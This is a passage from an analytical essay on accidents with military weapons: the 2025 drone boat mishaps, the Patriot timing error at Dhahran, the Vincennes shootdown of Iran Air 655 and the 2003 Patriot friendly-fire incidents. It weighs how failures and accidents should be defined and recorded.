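In July, a drone boat stalled during another test off the California coast. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and published the story on 20 August. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stationary boat from the footage as a Corsair, made by BlackSea's rival Saronic, and the moving one as a GARC.

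None of the accounts reports an injury in May or July. The captain who went into the water in June declined medical attention.

### What went wrong, and who said so

The cause of the June capsizing is fairly well established. According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent the drone a message that disabled the lock on its autonomy mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. The boats later got a physical button to block such commands and a prominent display of their current mode.

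The cause of the July collision is less clear. One anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both incidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. A software fault would explain why the Corsair had stopped, but not why the GARC failed to avoid it. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach", and L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Two people familiar with the matter said the Pentagon unit that had bought technology for the tests has since paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

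The first of the four questions has two answers in the June case, one for the machine alone and one for the machine with its operators. Once the lock was off, the GARC may at first have done what its software required, since it was manoeuvring away from a nearby object. The designers had presumably not planned for an object tied to the boat by a rope. Nobody has explained why the boat later turned back, so the machine itself may have failed. The machine and its operators together certainly failed, because nobody meant the boat to steer itself in the harbour.

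No one was harmed in any of the three cases, but someone easily might have been in June if the second captain had reacted more slowly. An engineer using the Pentagon's safety standard would probably still record the capsizing as a mishap if it damaged the towboat.

### Were the boats weapons?

The boats were almost certainly unarmed. Manson writes that Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned vessel. The U.S. Navy's *Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC)* (2025), a fact sheet last updated a week after the Reuters story, describes the Navy as "experimenting" with the boats and various payloads and mentions no weapon. UNIDIR's definitions apply to weapons, so if the captain had drowned, his death would have counted as an ordinary workplace accident.

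Within a year, however, US forces had used both models as weapons. On 12 July 2026 they used three Corsairs to strike a submarine and a ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base, according to Defense News' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). Five days later, off Hawaii, the Navy drove a GARC with an explosive warhead into the USS *Peleliu*, a decommissioned assault ship. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) describes the GARC as a specially equipped variant of a boat usually used for reconnaissance. A source quoted in TWZ's *Navy’s GARC Kamikaze Drone Boat Blew A Hole In Ex-USS Peleliu* (2026) said it ran on Lattice, the program involved in the May 2025 failure.

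Even an armed GARC is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. Operators can drive it by hand or give it a target to follow by radar, and if a person has picked the ship, the boat only has to reach it. The 2025 failures are still relevant because they involved steering, communications and switching between modes, which an armed boat also relies on. A mistaken command that starts an unarmed boat under tow could also start one carrying a warhead.

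### The Patriot's clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 people, and no Patriot battery fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Six Patriot batteries protected the area. Alpha Battery, which covered the air base, could not track the Scud, although it was switched on and had not broken down.

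The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that the radar first searches a wide stretch of sky. When it detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The computer then examines only a small area around that point, called the range gate. It confirms that the object is a Scud by finding it inside the gate, so it can't do this if the gate is in the wrong place.

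The computer counted time in tenths of a second. It had to convert this count to seconds for its prediction, which in effect meant multiplying by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is a recurring fraction, like a third in decimal (0.333...). The Patriot's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had room for only 24 bits, so the computer cut the fraction short and used a number slightly smaller than 0.1.

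The error in a single tick of the clock, which GAO does not give, can be calculated from the total. In 100 hours there are 360,000 seconds, or 3.6 million ticks. GAO puts the error after 100 hours at 0.3433 seconds, or about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. Cutting the binary form of 0.1 after 23 places, which would leave one of the 24 bits for the sign, produces the same error.

An error of a tenth of a millionth of a second sounds harmless, but it always went in the same direction, so it grew with every tick. GAO calculated how far the range gate would shift as a result:

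| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The gate's shift is the error in time multiplied by the speed of the target. A shift of 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds implies a speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,676 metres a second, which would make the shift about 575 metres. The difference does not affect the conclusion, because the Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent or more. That happened after about 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for over 100.

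This explanation omits a step. If the computer had subtracted one slow time from another equally slow one, the errors would have almost cancelled out. The drift could matter only if some part of the program used a more accurate time, which GAO does not discuss. But its auditors did examine the program's instructions and confirmed the Army's finding about the cause.

Alpha Battery did not perform as intended, but it may have performed as designed. The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to operate for only a few hours before moving. The rounding error was too small to matter in those conditions. In Saudi Arabia the Army left the batteries in place and ran them for days against much faster targets. If the direct cause is whatever was different this time, then it was the long run, and the rounding error was a background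 condition. A programmer would probably call the rounding error the direct cause and the long run a background condition. Either way, the assumption that nobody would run the system for so long is a clear case of inadvertent risk.

### Was Dhahran an accident?

Dhahran fits the UNIDIR wording that requires a failure if the results of a failure include harm that a working weapon might have prevented. It does not fit the other wording, which requires the weapon to cause the harm, because an Iraqi missile caused it. Asking whether the weapon exceeded its intended limits does not help, because a Patriot missile that stays in its launcher can't exceed them.

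The Dhahran failure could reasonably count as an accident, because the battery was there only to protect people, and people died when it failed. Likewise, if a smoke alarm fails and a family dies in the fire, most people would blame the alarm as well as the fire.

However, a working Patriot might not have saved the soldiers. The Army's project manager credited the system with success against 70 per cent of Iraqi Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the two main documents he cited did not support this. Even at 70 per cent, three Scuds in ten would have got through. Counting Dhahran as an accident would also make it hard to exclude any other attack that a faulty defence failed to stop, and it would treat deaths in a deliberate enemy attack as accidental.

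It seems better to call Dhahran a failure with fatal consequences and to record failures to protect separately from accidents. An army needs both records because it can reduce one number by increasing the other. If it sets a Patriot to require more evidence before firing, the Patriot is less likely to shoot down friendly aircraft, as Patriots did in Iraq in 2003, but more enemy missiles will get past it. An army that counted only accidents would wrongly conclude that the change had improved safety with no drawback.

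The case also shows that there may be no safe way for a weapon to fail. Engineers often design a machine to stop when something goes wrong, as the drone boats did in May 2025. Stopping is safe on an empty sea, but two months later a stationary boat was in the path of another. Stopping is also dangerous for a weapon that protects a barracks, because it leaves the people inside undefended.

### What a clean record proves

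If an army has used a weapon 300 times without an accident, that is too few uses to show that the accident rate is close to zero.

If the chance of an accident in each use is *p*, and the uses are independent, the chance of no accidents in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians consider such a record surprising if its chance is below 5 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the accident rate is the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *n* is large, this value is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

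For 300 uses the bound is 3/300, or 1 per cent. A weapon that causes an accident once in every hundred uses still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 without one. The army would need 3,000 accident-free uses to bring the bound down to one in a thousand, and about three million to reach the Pentagon's one-in-a-million threshold for an improbable mishap.

Harmless failures are useful evidence because they are more common than accidents. In the invented count from the first section, the weapon failed in 5 per cent of its uses and caused an accident in 0.5 per cent. Over 300 uses, such a weapon has a 22 per cent chance of causing no accidents, so an army that recorded only accidents might think it was safe. But the weapon would fail about 15 times on average, and the chance of no failures is around one in five million. An army that recorded 15 failures could estimate the failure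 rate at between 3 and 8 per cent and start looking for the causes.

To estimate accidents from failures, the army also has to know what share of failures hurt someone, and tests are a poor guide to that. The Navy tests its boats in waters with few bystanders, but a war may take them into a busy strait. If one in ten failures causes an accident on a test range, the share could be much higher in combat.

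The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the uses are independent and resemble future uses. Suppose the Army had run a Patriot 300 times, for eight hours each time, and restarted it after every run. This fault would not have caused a failure in such runs, however many times the Army repeated them, because the range gate would never have shifted by more than 20 per cent. After 300 runs without a failure, the rule would have put the failure rate at no more than 1 per cent, yet after 100 hours without a restart, failure against a Scud was practically certain.

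New software raises a similar difficulty, because experience with an old version is evidence about a new one only to the extent that the relevant parts are unchanged. The Army modified the Patriot's program six times during the conflict. The *2025 Annual Report* from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes live tests across all combat scenarios as "simply not feasible" and recommends simulation to fill the gap. But a simulation can include only the conditions that somebody thought of, and the Patriot's engineers had not considered that a battery might run for four days.

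Even basic figures, such as the number of failures, are often missing. After two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in November 2025, the company said that the model had flown more than 2,000 hours, but gave no results for those hours. Reuters could not determine how many flights had failed. Without that number, a failure rate cannot be calculated from the hours flown.

### Near misses

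A near miss is a failure, or a deterioration short of failure, that could have hurt someone but did not. Records of near misses can show how, and how often, a weapon goes wrong. The Army had such a record two weeks before the Patriot failure at Dhahran.

On 11 February 1991 the Patriot's project office received Israeli data which showed that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it was 2.5 per cent an hour, or 50 per cent after 20 hours. The Army could have calculated this 20-hour limit before any Patriot missed a target, but according to GAO it did not. Officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time.

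The Army corrected the program and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long, because officials presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Alpha Battery must have been started on that day or earlier. Restarting it would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A restart at any time in the 20 hours before the attack would have kept the Scud within the range gate. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the soldiers died.

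The data were Israeli because American units had not collected any. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders decided against using portable ones, which they feared might shut the system down unexpectedly. The worry was understandable in the middle of a war, when the danger of a shutdown was more obvious than the benefit of the data. The same problem probably affects near-miss reporting in general. The person who makes the record bears the burden immediately, while any benefit goes to somebody else later. A shift of 20 per cent is also easy to overlook, because the weapon still works.

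Failures also go unreported for commercial and institutional reasons. In South Africa, according to the minister, the maker of the Lohatla gun had not passed on what it knew about a similar failure abroad. In California, companies competing for Navy contracts were testing their products side by side, and according to Manson they began to share safety lessons only after the June capsizing. A company that reports its own failures may lose work to a rival that doesn't. Anduril has defended its failures as "an essential and unavoidable part of the development process", which is true of most new machines, but the argument works only if the people who will use the machine also learn about the failures. Anduril published its account of them after Reuters had asked for comment.

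For these reasons, a low number of reported near misses is hard to interpret. A unit with few reports may have a reliable weapon, or its crews may have learnt that reporting causes trouble. A rise in reports after a new commander arrives could mean that crews have become more willing to report.

The public knows about the 2025 tests mainly because people talked to journalists. DefenseScoop first reported the capsizing, Reuters obtained the collision videos, and the press reported the sailors' May warning six months later. Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on such coverage and can repeat or add to its errors. The AI Incident Database's summary of the capsizing, *Incident 1561*, correctly mentions an inadvertent command. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an entry with a machine-written summary, attributes both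 the capsizing and the collision to software glitches. An engineer who relied on it would look for a coding error in the June case and might not think of adding a button.

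## USS Vincennes, 1988: people killed while the machine worked

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers, displays and missiles, tracked the airliner correctly throughout, but the crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

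Captain Will Rogers decided to fire and turned the key himself, so this was not an autonomous attack. The ship also carried an automatic gun for close-range defence, but the crew had it on hold. The case is still a good test of UNIDIR's definition, under which every accident is a kind of failure, because it is hard to say what failed.

Most of the evidence comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. He had the crew's testimony and the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar's output and the buttons that many of the operators pressed, but he did not have the airliner's flight recorders. The tapes are strong evidence, and witnesses on a second American ship, the frigate *Sides*, confirmed that the aircraft was climbing. The report's conclusions about blame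 deserve more caution, since a naval officer was judging other naval officers.

### Seven minutes

The United States had been escorting tankers through the Gulf since 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq. That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the *Vincennes*'s helicopter. The cruiser went after them and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. Four minutes later, and 27 minutes late, flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. Its route led towards the ship.

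The airliner climbed steadily and stayed inside its 20-mile-wide airway. Its transponder, a radio that answers a radar's query with a code, sent 6760 in the mode that civil aircraft use. The table compares the ship's tapes with what its crew reported (distances are in nautical miles).

| Time (GMT) | Distance from ship | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | 900 feet, civil code | "Unknown, assumed enemy" |
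| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 feet, 334 knots, civil code only | A military code, possible F-14 |
| 06:52 | 20 miles | About 10,000 feet, climbing | "Iranian F-14", in a radio warning |
| 06:54:00 | 12 miles | 12,370 feet, 380 knots, climbing | Descending and speeding up |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles (missile hits) | 13,500 feet, 383 knots | 7,800 feet, 445 knots, in a later report |

Rogers turned the key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and took 21 seconds to reach the airliner. He had known of the aircraft as a possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds, and had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. The crew had sent repeated warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies, and nobody on the airliner had answered.

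The public heard the crew's version first. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all of them.

### How the crew came to see a fighter

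The F-14 identification probably began with a device for reading transponder codes. It picks up replies only from within a band of distances, called a range gate, that the operator sets. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The gate had to be moved by hand and did not follow the aircraft, so the device kept reading replies from the airfield. It showed code 1100 in a military mode, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code, because the weather that day was carrying radio signals unusually far.

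The operator announced a possible F-14, and the rest of the team soon accepted the identification. One officer jumped up and told Rogers that the plane might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

The mistake about height is harder to explain. As the aircraft came within 15 miles, a petty officer who passed information to the senior officers began reporting that it was descending. The small read-out on his own console would have shown it climbing. So would the read-out in front of the officer who advised Rogers on air threats, but he passed the reports on without checking it. Both men could also see the commanders' large screens, which showed each aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its height in real time.

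Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously fits new information to what he already expects. Fogarty also considered a simpler possibility, that the petty officer may have correctly called out only the distance in miles ("eleven, ten, nine") and his listeners may have taken it for height in thousands of feet.

A reused track number may have added to the confusion. The ships' computers gave each aircraft a number and shared it by data link. The *Vincennes* first listed flight 655 as 4474, while the *Sides* listed it as 4131. Aegis correctly matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later the British warship *Manchester* sent out 4474 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone who then entered the old number would have seen data for the wrong aircraft.

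Somebody on the *Vincennes* selected 4474 for five seconds, when the distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported 445 knots for the airliner, which never went much above 380. Fogarty concluded that the tracks had not crossed, because the data link never gave two aircraft the number 4131 at once. But an operator could still have entered an old number, so the reused number is a plausible cause of the wrong speed. It is a weaker explanation for the wrong height, because the system dropped 4474 again some forty seconds after that selection, apparently just before the reports of descent began to reach Rogers.

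The crew's memories don't settle the matter either. One crewman remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but Fogarty found that this was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the plane was falling into the sea.

### Did the system fail?

If "failure" is read narrowly to cover only the equipment, nothing relevant failed. Fogarty wrote that Aegis "functioned as designed", and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Navy leaders had feared a different finding, according to Time's *blaming men not machines*. But if nothing failed, the 290 deaths do not count as an accident under UNIDIR's stricter wording.

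Few of those involved would have accepted that result. Crowe called the shooting an accident, as did the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, which ran its own investigation. ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992) reproduces a council resolution of March 1989 that attributes the "accidental destruction" of the airliner to events and "errors in identification". Iran had asked the council to recognise an international crime. Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988* puts the flight in the same category as deliberate attacks on aircraft.

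The ICAO investigators found the airliner's crew properly qualified and saw no sign that they were unfit to fly (conclusions reprinted in ICAO, 1989). Crowe still blamed the pilots for not listening to the distress frequency. Fogarty thought they were probably too busy, since they had to talk to two sets of controllers while climbing.

The Defense Department defines failure broadly enough to include human error and poor interaction between people and machines. By that definition, the system failed and the shooting was an accident. The false reports of descent were human errors, and the range gate stayed at the airfield at least partly because of poor interaction between the crew and the system.

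The people killed were also outside the intended limits, if those limits refer to a kind of target rather than a particular object. Rogers meant to destroy the aircraft on his screen, and he did, but only because he believed it was attacking. His rules allowed him to fire on aircraft that were hostile or showed hostile intent. The limits have to refer to a kind of target, because otherwise Rogers stayed within them and no mistaken identification could ever count as an accident. Whether an honest mistake like this is lawful is a separate question.

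### Leveson on safety and reliability

The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that accidents can happen even when nothing breaks. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety and reliability as different properties. A part is reliable if it keeps meeting its specification. Safety is a property of the whole system and depends on whether the parts, working together, lead to harm. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* quotes her conclusion that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

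Parts that each work properly can be dangerous in combination, so reliability is not enough to make a system safe. Leveson calls the resulting accidents component interaction accidents. UNIDIR's example of aircraft that crashed while the autopilot was working correctly fits this description, and so does flight 655. The range gate stayed where the operator had put it, and the large screens showed everything they were built to show. Neither was a malfunction, and on a quiet day neither would have mattered much. Software is particularly prone to such accidents because a program can meet its specification when the specification is wrong.

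A system can be safe without being reliable, because a failure can leave it safe. To launch, the officer coordinating air defence on the *Vincennes* had to choose a type of weapon. The console displayed "select weapon", and he pressed the wrong button five times before he found the right one, three seconds after Rogers turned the key. If he had never found it, the 290 people who died might have lived. Reliability can even make a weapon less safe, because a missile that reliably hits its target is more dangerous when the crew has chosen the wrong target.

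Reliability still matters, even given Leveson's distinction. In a fairly simple mechanical device, most accidents start with something breaking, so better parts make it safer. Stronger pins in the gun at Lohatla would probably have saved nine soldiers. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2003) therefore asks which kinds of industry and system suit each approach.

For complex systems, she proposes treating safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem". The designer decides what the system must never do, then finds out who or what prevents it. On the *Vincennes*, one such rule might have been that nobody fires because of a reported descent until a second person has checked the report against the radar. No procedure on the ship enforced that. Crowe later recommended similar safeguards, including having a senior officer confirm important late reports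 and a large screen show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

Extra people watching the same aircraft are a weaker safeguard than they seem. Three other crew members supported the petty officer's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached it independently. If four observers each have a 10 per cent chance of making this mistake, all four will be wrong once in 10,000 times when they judge independently, but once in ten when three of them repeat the first. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on system safety, favours measures that remove the opportunity for error, such as plugs that fit only the correct socket.

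### What the wide definition costs

A defender of UNIDIR can accept what Leveson says about components and still hold that every accident is a failure. In her examples, no component failed, but the system as a whole did not perform as intended if it includes the crew, the displays and the procedures. Leveson is talking about components and the Defense Department about whole systems, so they don't contradict each other.

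This reply seems to cover almost any bad outcome. Suppose nobody on the *Vincennes* had seen a military code and the petty officer had reported the height correctly. Crowe thought it unlikely that the crew would have acted differently without the F-14 identification, and he doubted that the reported descent settled the decision. An unidentified aircraft from a partly military airfield would still have been approaching during a battle without answering. If Crowe was right, Rogers might have killed the same 290 people even without those mistakes. The Defense Department's list would still cover the case, because it includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

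Crowe may have been wrong. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. But the example shows how broad the definition is. If anything that ends badly counts as a failure, then every accident is a failure by definition, and we learn nothing about the weapon from calling an accident a failure.

Records of harmless failures are useful only if people can recognise a failure when nobody has been hurt. The large screens had lacked live altitude readings long before 3 July. If that became a failure only when the ship shot down an airliner, no earlier record could have included it.

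A reasonable compromise is to count something as a failure only if it departs from a standard that someone could have stated beforehand. By this test, reporting that a climbing aircraft is descending is a failure, whether or not anyone fires. A screen that was never meant to show altitude met its standard, but the standard was poor, so the screen belongs under inadvertent risk. The downing of Flight 655 then counts as an accident even under UNIDIR's stricter wording, as long as the crew is considered part of the system. If Rogers had fired after receiving correct reports, the deaths would have involved no failure, and they would be an accident only under UNIDIR's looser wording.

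Several other conditions also count as inadvertent risk. American ships had instructions to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crist ordered his staff to correct those instructions after the shooting. Each ship had one radio for talking to civil aircraft, and changing its preset frequencies could take more than an hour. The regional command did not send its ships airline timetables until 28 June. On 8 June, the USS *Halyburton* challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai, and the pilot turned as the ship directed and almost hit another airliner. The embassy apologized, but the warnings in use in July still did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

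### People misidentify targets without machines

People also attack the wrong targets without computers and displays, so it would be unfair to blame the technology for every such mistake. Ramos (2026) describes one of his own in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, but his men hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

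Ramos nevertheless argues that a person should decide whether to kill in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use behaviour, context and social cues to judge which. A computer compares the image with patterns it has learnt. In his words, "AI computes; it does not judge." He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered settings, such as the open ocean or structured airspace. He also thinks that a system that pointed out contradictions between his sources might have helped him in 2009.

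Flight 655 only partly fits this argument. The airliner was in structured airspace, where Ramos is more willing to trust machines, and the context he values helped mislead the crew. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the American frigate *Stark* the year before. But the captain of the *Sides* also relied on context, including what earlier flights had done, and decided the same aircraft was no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

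A machine that flagged contradictions would probably have helped on the *Vincennes*, where the spoken reports disagreed with the radar. That supports keeping both the person and the machine, though UNIDIR warned that such teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm. Automation bias explains only a small part of what happened, because the crew's worst mistake contradicted what the machine showed. It matters more to the Patriot shootings of 2003. One airliner and one firefight are not enough to establish whether people or machines make more mistakes, which would take error rates for both at the same task.

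A fully automatic *Vincennes* might not have spared the airliner either. The crew had loaded a rule that made the computer label some unidentified aircraft as assumed enemies, but only those flying at 55,000 feet or higher and at 1,150 knots or more. Flight 655 was far too low and slow to meet it. The standing instruction about aircraft from Iran had no such limits. If programmers had built that instruction into an automatic weapon, and set the weapon to destroy any assumed enemy that ignored warnings and came within ten miles, it would have fired on the airliner even though it measured the plane's height correctly.

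## Patriot friendly fire in Iraq, 2003: accidents and the conditions behind them

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American soldiers operating Patriot missile batteries believed incorrect information from their computers, unlike the crew of the *Vincennes* fifteen years earlier, who had believed something that their computer's data contradicted. Patriots shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. On 24 March, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that was tracking it.

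The best evidence on the Tornado is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). It summarises a board of inquiry that had the aircraft's data recorder and British and US witnesses. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed all three incidents but published only a short summary. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a personal account by a psychologist who worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years. Hawley is well informed but not neutral, since he had warned the Army about Patriot's automation in 1992.

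A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. In semi-automatic mode, its computer tracks and classifies objects in the sky but fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the American definition. In 2003 the batteries were there to shoot down ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

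### Two aircraft and a radar

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time. (British records give the date as 22 March because it was still before midnight in Greenwich.) The pilot had just begun his descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. The crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile killed both men on board the Tornado instantly.

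The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The pilot fired a HARM, an American anti-radiation missile, and damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery, according to an official quoted in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003).

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby to give people a second look before firing. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, he wanted only to prepare. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot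 under pressure, so his words were in effect an order to fire. The Patriots destroyed an F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had named American Patriots among his main worries in his last e-mail home.

Accounts differ on what the radar detected. According to a news report of US Central Command's findings, held in the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and the coordination centre then labelled its path a missile track. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that two batteries reported a missile and that Central Command's summary does not explain why. Hawley instead attributes the track to electromagnetic interference, with no real object behind it. In this account, the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected target, found no missile, and homed in on White's aircraft,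 which happened to be nearby.

Hawley's version explains more, and it resembles the accident involving the freighter *Jagvivek*, in which a missile searched an area and found the wrong ship. But he gives no data to support it, and Scharre, who consulted him, writes that Army investigators still did not know why the interceptor had targeted the jet. In both versions, the computer reported a ballistic missile where none existed.

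### Was it the same mistake each time?

| | Tornado | F-16 | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what fired | Patriot crew | F-16 pilot | Patriot in automatic mode, after an order to make launchers ready |
| The mistake | Aircraft taken for an anti-radiation missile | Patriot radar taken for an enemy one | Aircraft, or interference, taken for a ballistic missile |
| Harm to people | Two killed | None | One killed |
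| Accident in UNIDIR's sense? | Yes, if the missing codes or the transponder count as failures of the system | No | Yes |

The evidence does not show that the same fault caused all three events, two of which were fatal. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* called the F/A-18 shootdown the third known time that a Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy. But a radar can track a friendly aircraft without anyone having misidentified it, and the only error the Defense Science Board identifies in the F-16 incident is that the aircraft fired on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

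It is uncertain whether the Patriot would have fired on the F-16. The Washington Post, quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003), reported that the battery had apparently locked on and prepared to fire. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) reports, without giving a source, that the crew had left the battery on automatic while taking cover from Iraqi mortars, and that the software apparently recognised the F-16 as friendly. The pilot may have prevented a third shootdown if the Post was right, but if StrategyPage was right, he attacked a battery that had correctly identified his aircraft and was no threat to him.

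All three cases therefore involved difficulty telling friend from enemy, but they probably did not share the same fault. The F-16 incident was a failure without injury if the system includes the pilot and the people who should have told him where the batteries were. Nobody has established that the Patriot itself failed in that incident.

Other sources give better evidence of harmless Patriot failures. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriots targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000 and made simulated attacks on friendly forces in another in April 2002. The analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, says that more than a few allied aircrews had to take evasive action during the war after a Patriot radar locked on to them. As before Dhahran, the Army had warning from near misses but did not correct the problem in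 time.

### The direct cause, and who gets to name it

The British board concluded that the immediate cause of the Tornado's loss was a Patriot missile, and it listed eight contributory factors. Announcing the findings to parliament, the defence minister Caplin (2004) said that "no single cause was to blame". US Central Command, however, said that a failure in the aircraft's transponder had led the Patriot to misidentify it, and that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" without negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

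The two governments agreed on the facts, but the American summary begins with a fault in a British aircraft, while five of the eight factors the British listed concern the American battery. Naming one factor as the cause also assigns blame, which is a reason to distrust the choice.

The direct cause is best described as the combination of the transponder's silence and the aircraft's descent. The test used so far, that the direct cause is whatever was different this time, does not clearly single out either one. The transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. But the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission, so it may have been silent for hours without a Patriot firing. Then, at the end, the aircraft began descending on a path that matched the computer's criteria for a missile.

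It is less obvious that the Patriot failed, because the computer applied the criteria its programmers had given it and the crew followed their rules of engagement. The battery's clearest departure from a standard that someone could have stated beforehand was that nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, so it could query the Tornado only in the encrypted Mode 4. The missing codes may not have mattered, because a power failure might have disabled both modes on the aircraft. Under UNIDIR's stricter wording, the deaths are therefore an accident only if the missing codes or a fault in the aircraft's transponder counts as a failure of the weapon system. Most people would find it odd for that to decide whether the deaths were an accident.

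The F/A-18 shootdown is easier to classify because both the machine and its operators failed. The computer reported a missile that did not exist, and an officer gave an order that had an effect he did not intend.

### Conditions that were there all along

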